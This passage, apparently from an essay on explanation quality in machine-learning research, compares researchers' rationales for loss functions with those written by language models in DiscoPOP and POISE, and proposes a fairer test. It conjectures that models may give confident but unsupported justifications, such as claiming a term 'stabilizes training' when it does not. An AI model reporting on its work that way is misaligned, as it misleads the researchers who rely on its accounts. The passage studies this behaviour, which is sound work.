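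Lipton and Steinhardt also describe papers that propose several changes without ablations, when perhaps only one of the changes helped. For example, researchers had credited a series of gains in language modelling to new network designs. Melis and colleagues showed that the gains came from better tuning, and that a design hardly changed since 1997 did best when tuned equally well. Lipton and Steinhardt warn about suggestive technical names too, which can imply claims that nobody has argued for. "Adaptive quantile loss" and "validity masking" are plausible examples.

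In the essay, Steinhardt explains why he wrote misleading explanations, which researchers in this field rarely do. He admits that he presented intuitions as explanations in his own earlier papers, and says he was reluctant to label a core part of the argument as speculative. His account suggests that researchers can write misleading explanations even when they understand the method. Reviewers reward novelty and technical depth, which gives authors a motive to sound more certain than they are.

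Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to make a point, so their essay can't show how common the faults are. They also describe papers that avoid these faults. The paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, compares the technique at length with sexual reproduction, but keeps this speculation in a section labelled "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a result.

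Language models learn from papers like these, so their rationales may imitate the papers' explanations, for example by claiming that a new term "stabilizes training" when it doesn't. No study appears to have tested this conjecture for loss functions. The prompt could be responsible instead. DiscoPOP's prompt asks for a thought before every loss, which encourages a confident justification whatever the model has read. Researchers could test part of the conjecture by giving a model the same earlier losses with either carefully hedged or overconfident descriptions, then counting the unsupported claims in its next rationale.

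### Where the comparison is unfair

Researchers have scrutinized human-designed losses far more than model-proposed ones. After Engstrom and colleagues, another group trained 250,000 agents to find out which choices in PPO and related algorithms matter, and a third group listed 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games. Nobody has examined LRML or VM-AV-GRPO that closely. A fault in PPO's explanation is therefore much more likely to be publicly known than an equally serious fault in a model's rationale. The human cases here are also famous partly because someone found a problem, so they are weak evidence of how often researchers are wrong.

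Other differences favour the humans. Schulman and colleagues wrote their explanation after seeing the results and could drop ideas that had failed. GPT-4 wrote a few sentences before each test, and the DiscoPOP paper prints a whole run of these notes, including those for losses that didn't work. The human equivalent would be a researcher's unpublished notebook. Gemini wrote its diagnoses in POISE after the results were in, so in this respect they are closer to a published paper.

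The two kinds of explanation also differ in who wrote them, though both can mix human and model writing. Researchers selected and summarized much of the record of POISE and the evolved training rules, so some of the mistakes in those accounts may be the researchers' own. Many researchers now write papers with the help of language models, so a recent paper isn't always a purely human explanation.

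A fairer test would give researchers and language models the code for the same new losses and ask both for short rationales before anyone trains a model. Experimenters would then score the rationales with the prediction test proposed earlier. The researchers would need to design losses for a living, and neither group should know which losses had already done well in a search.
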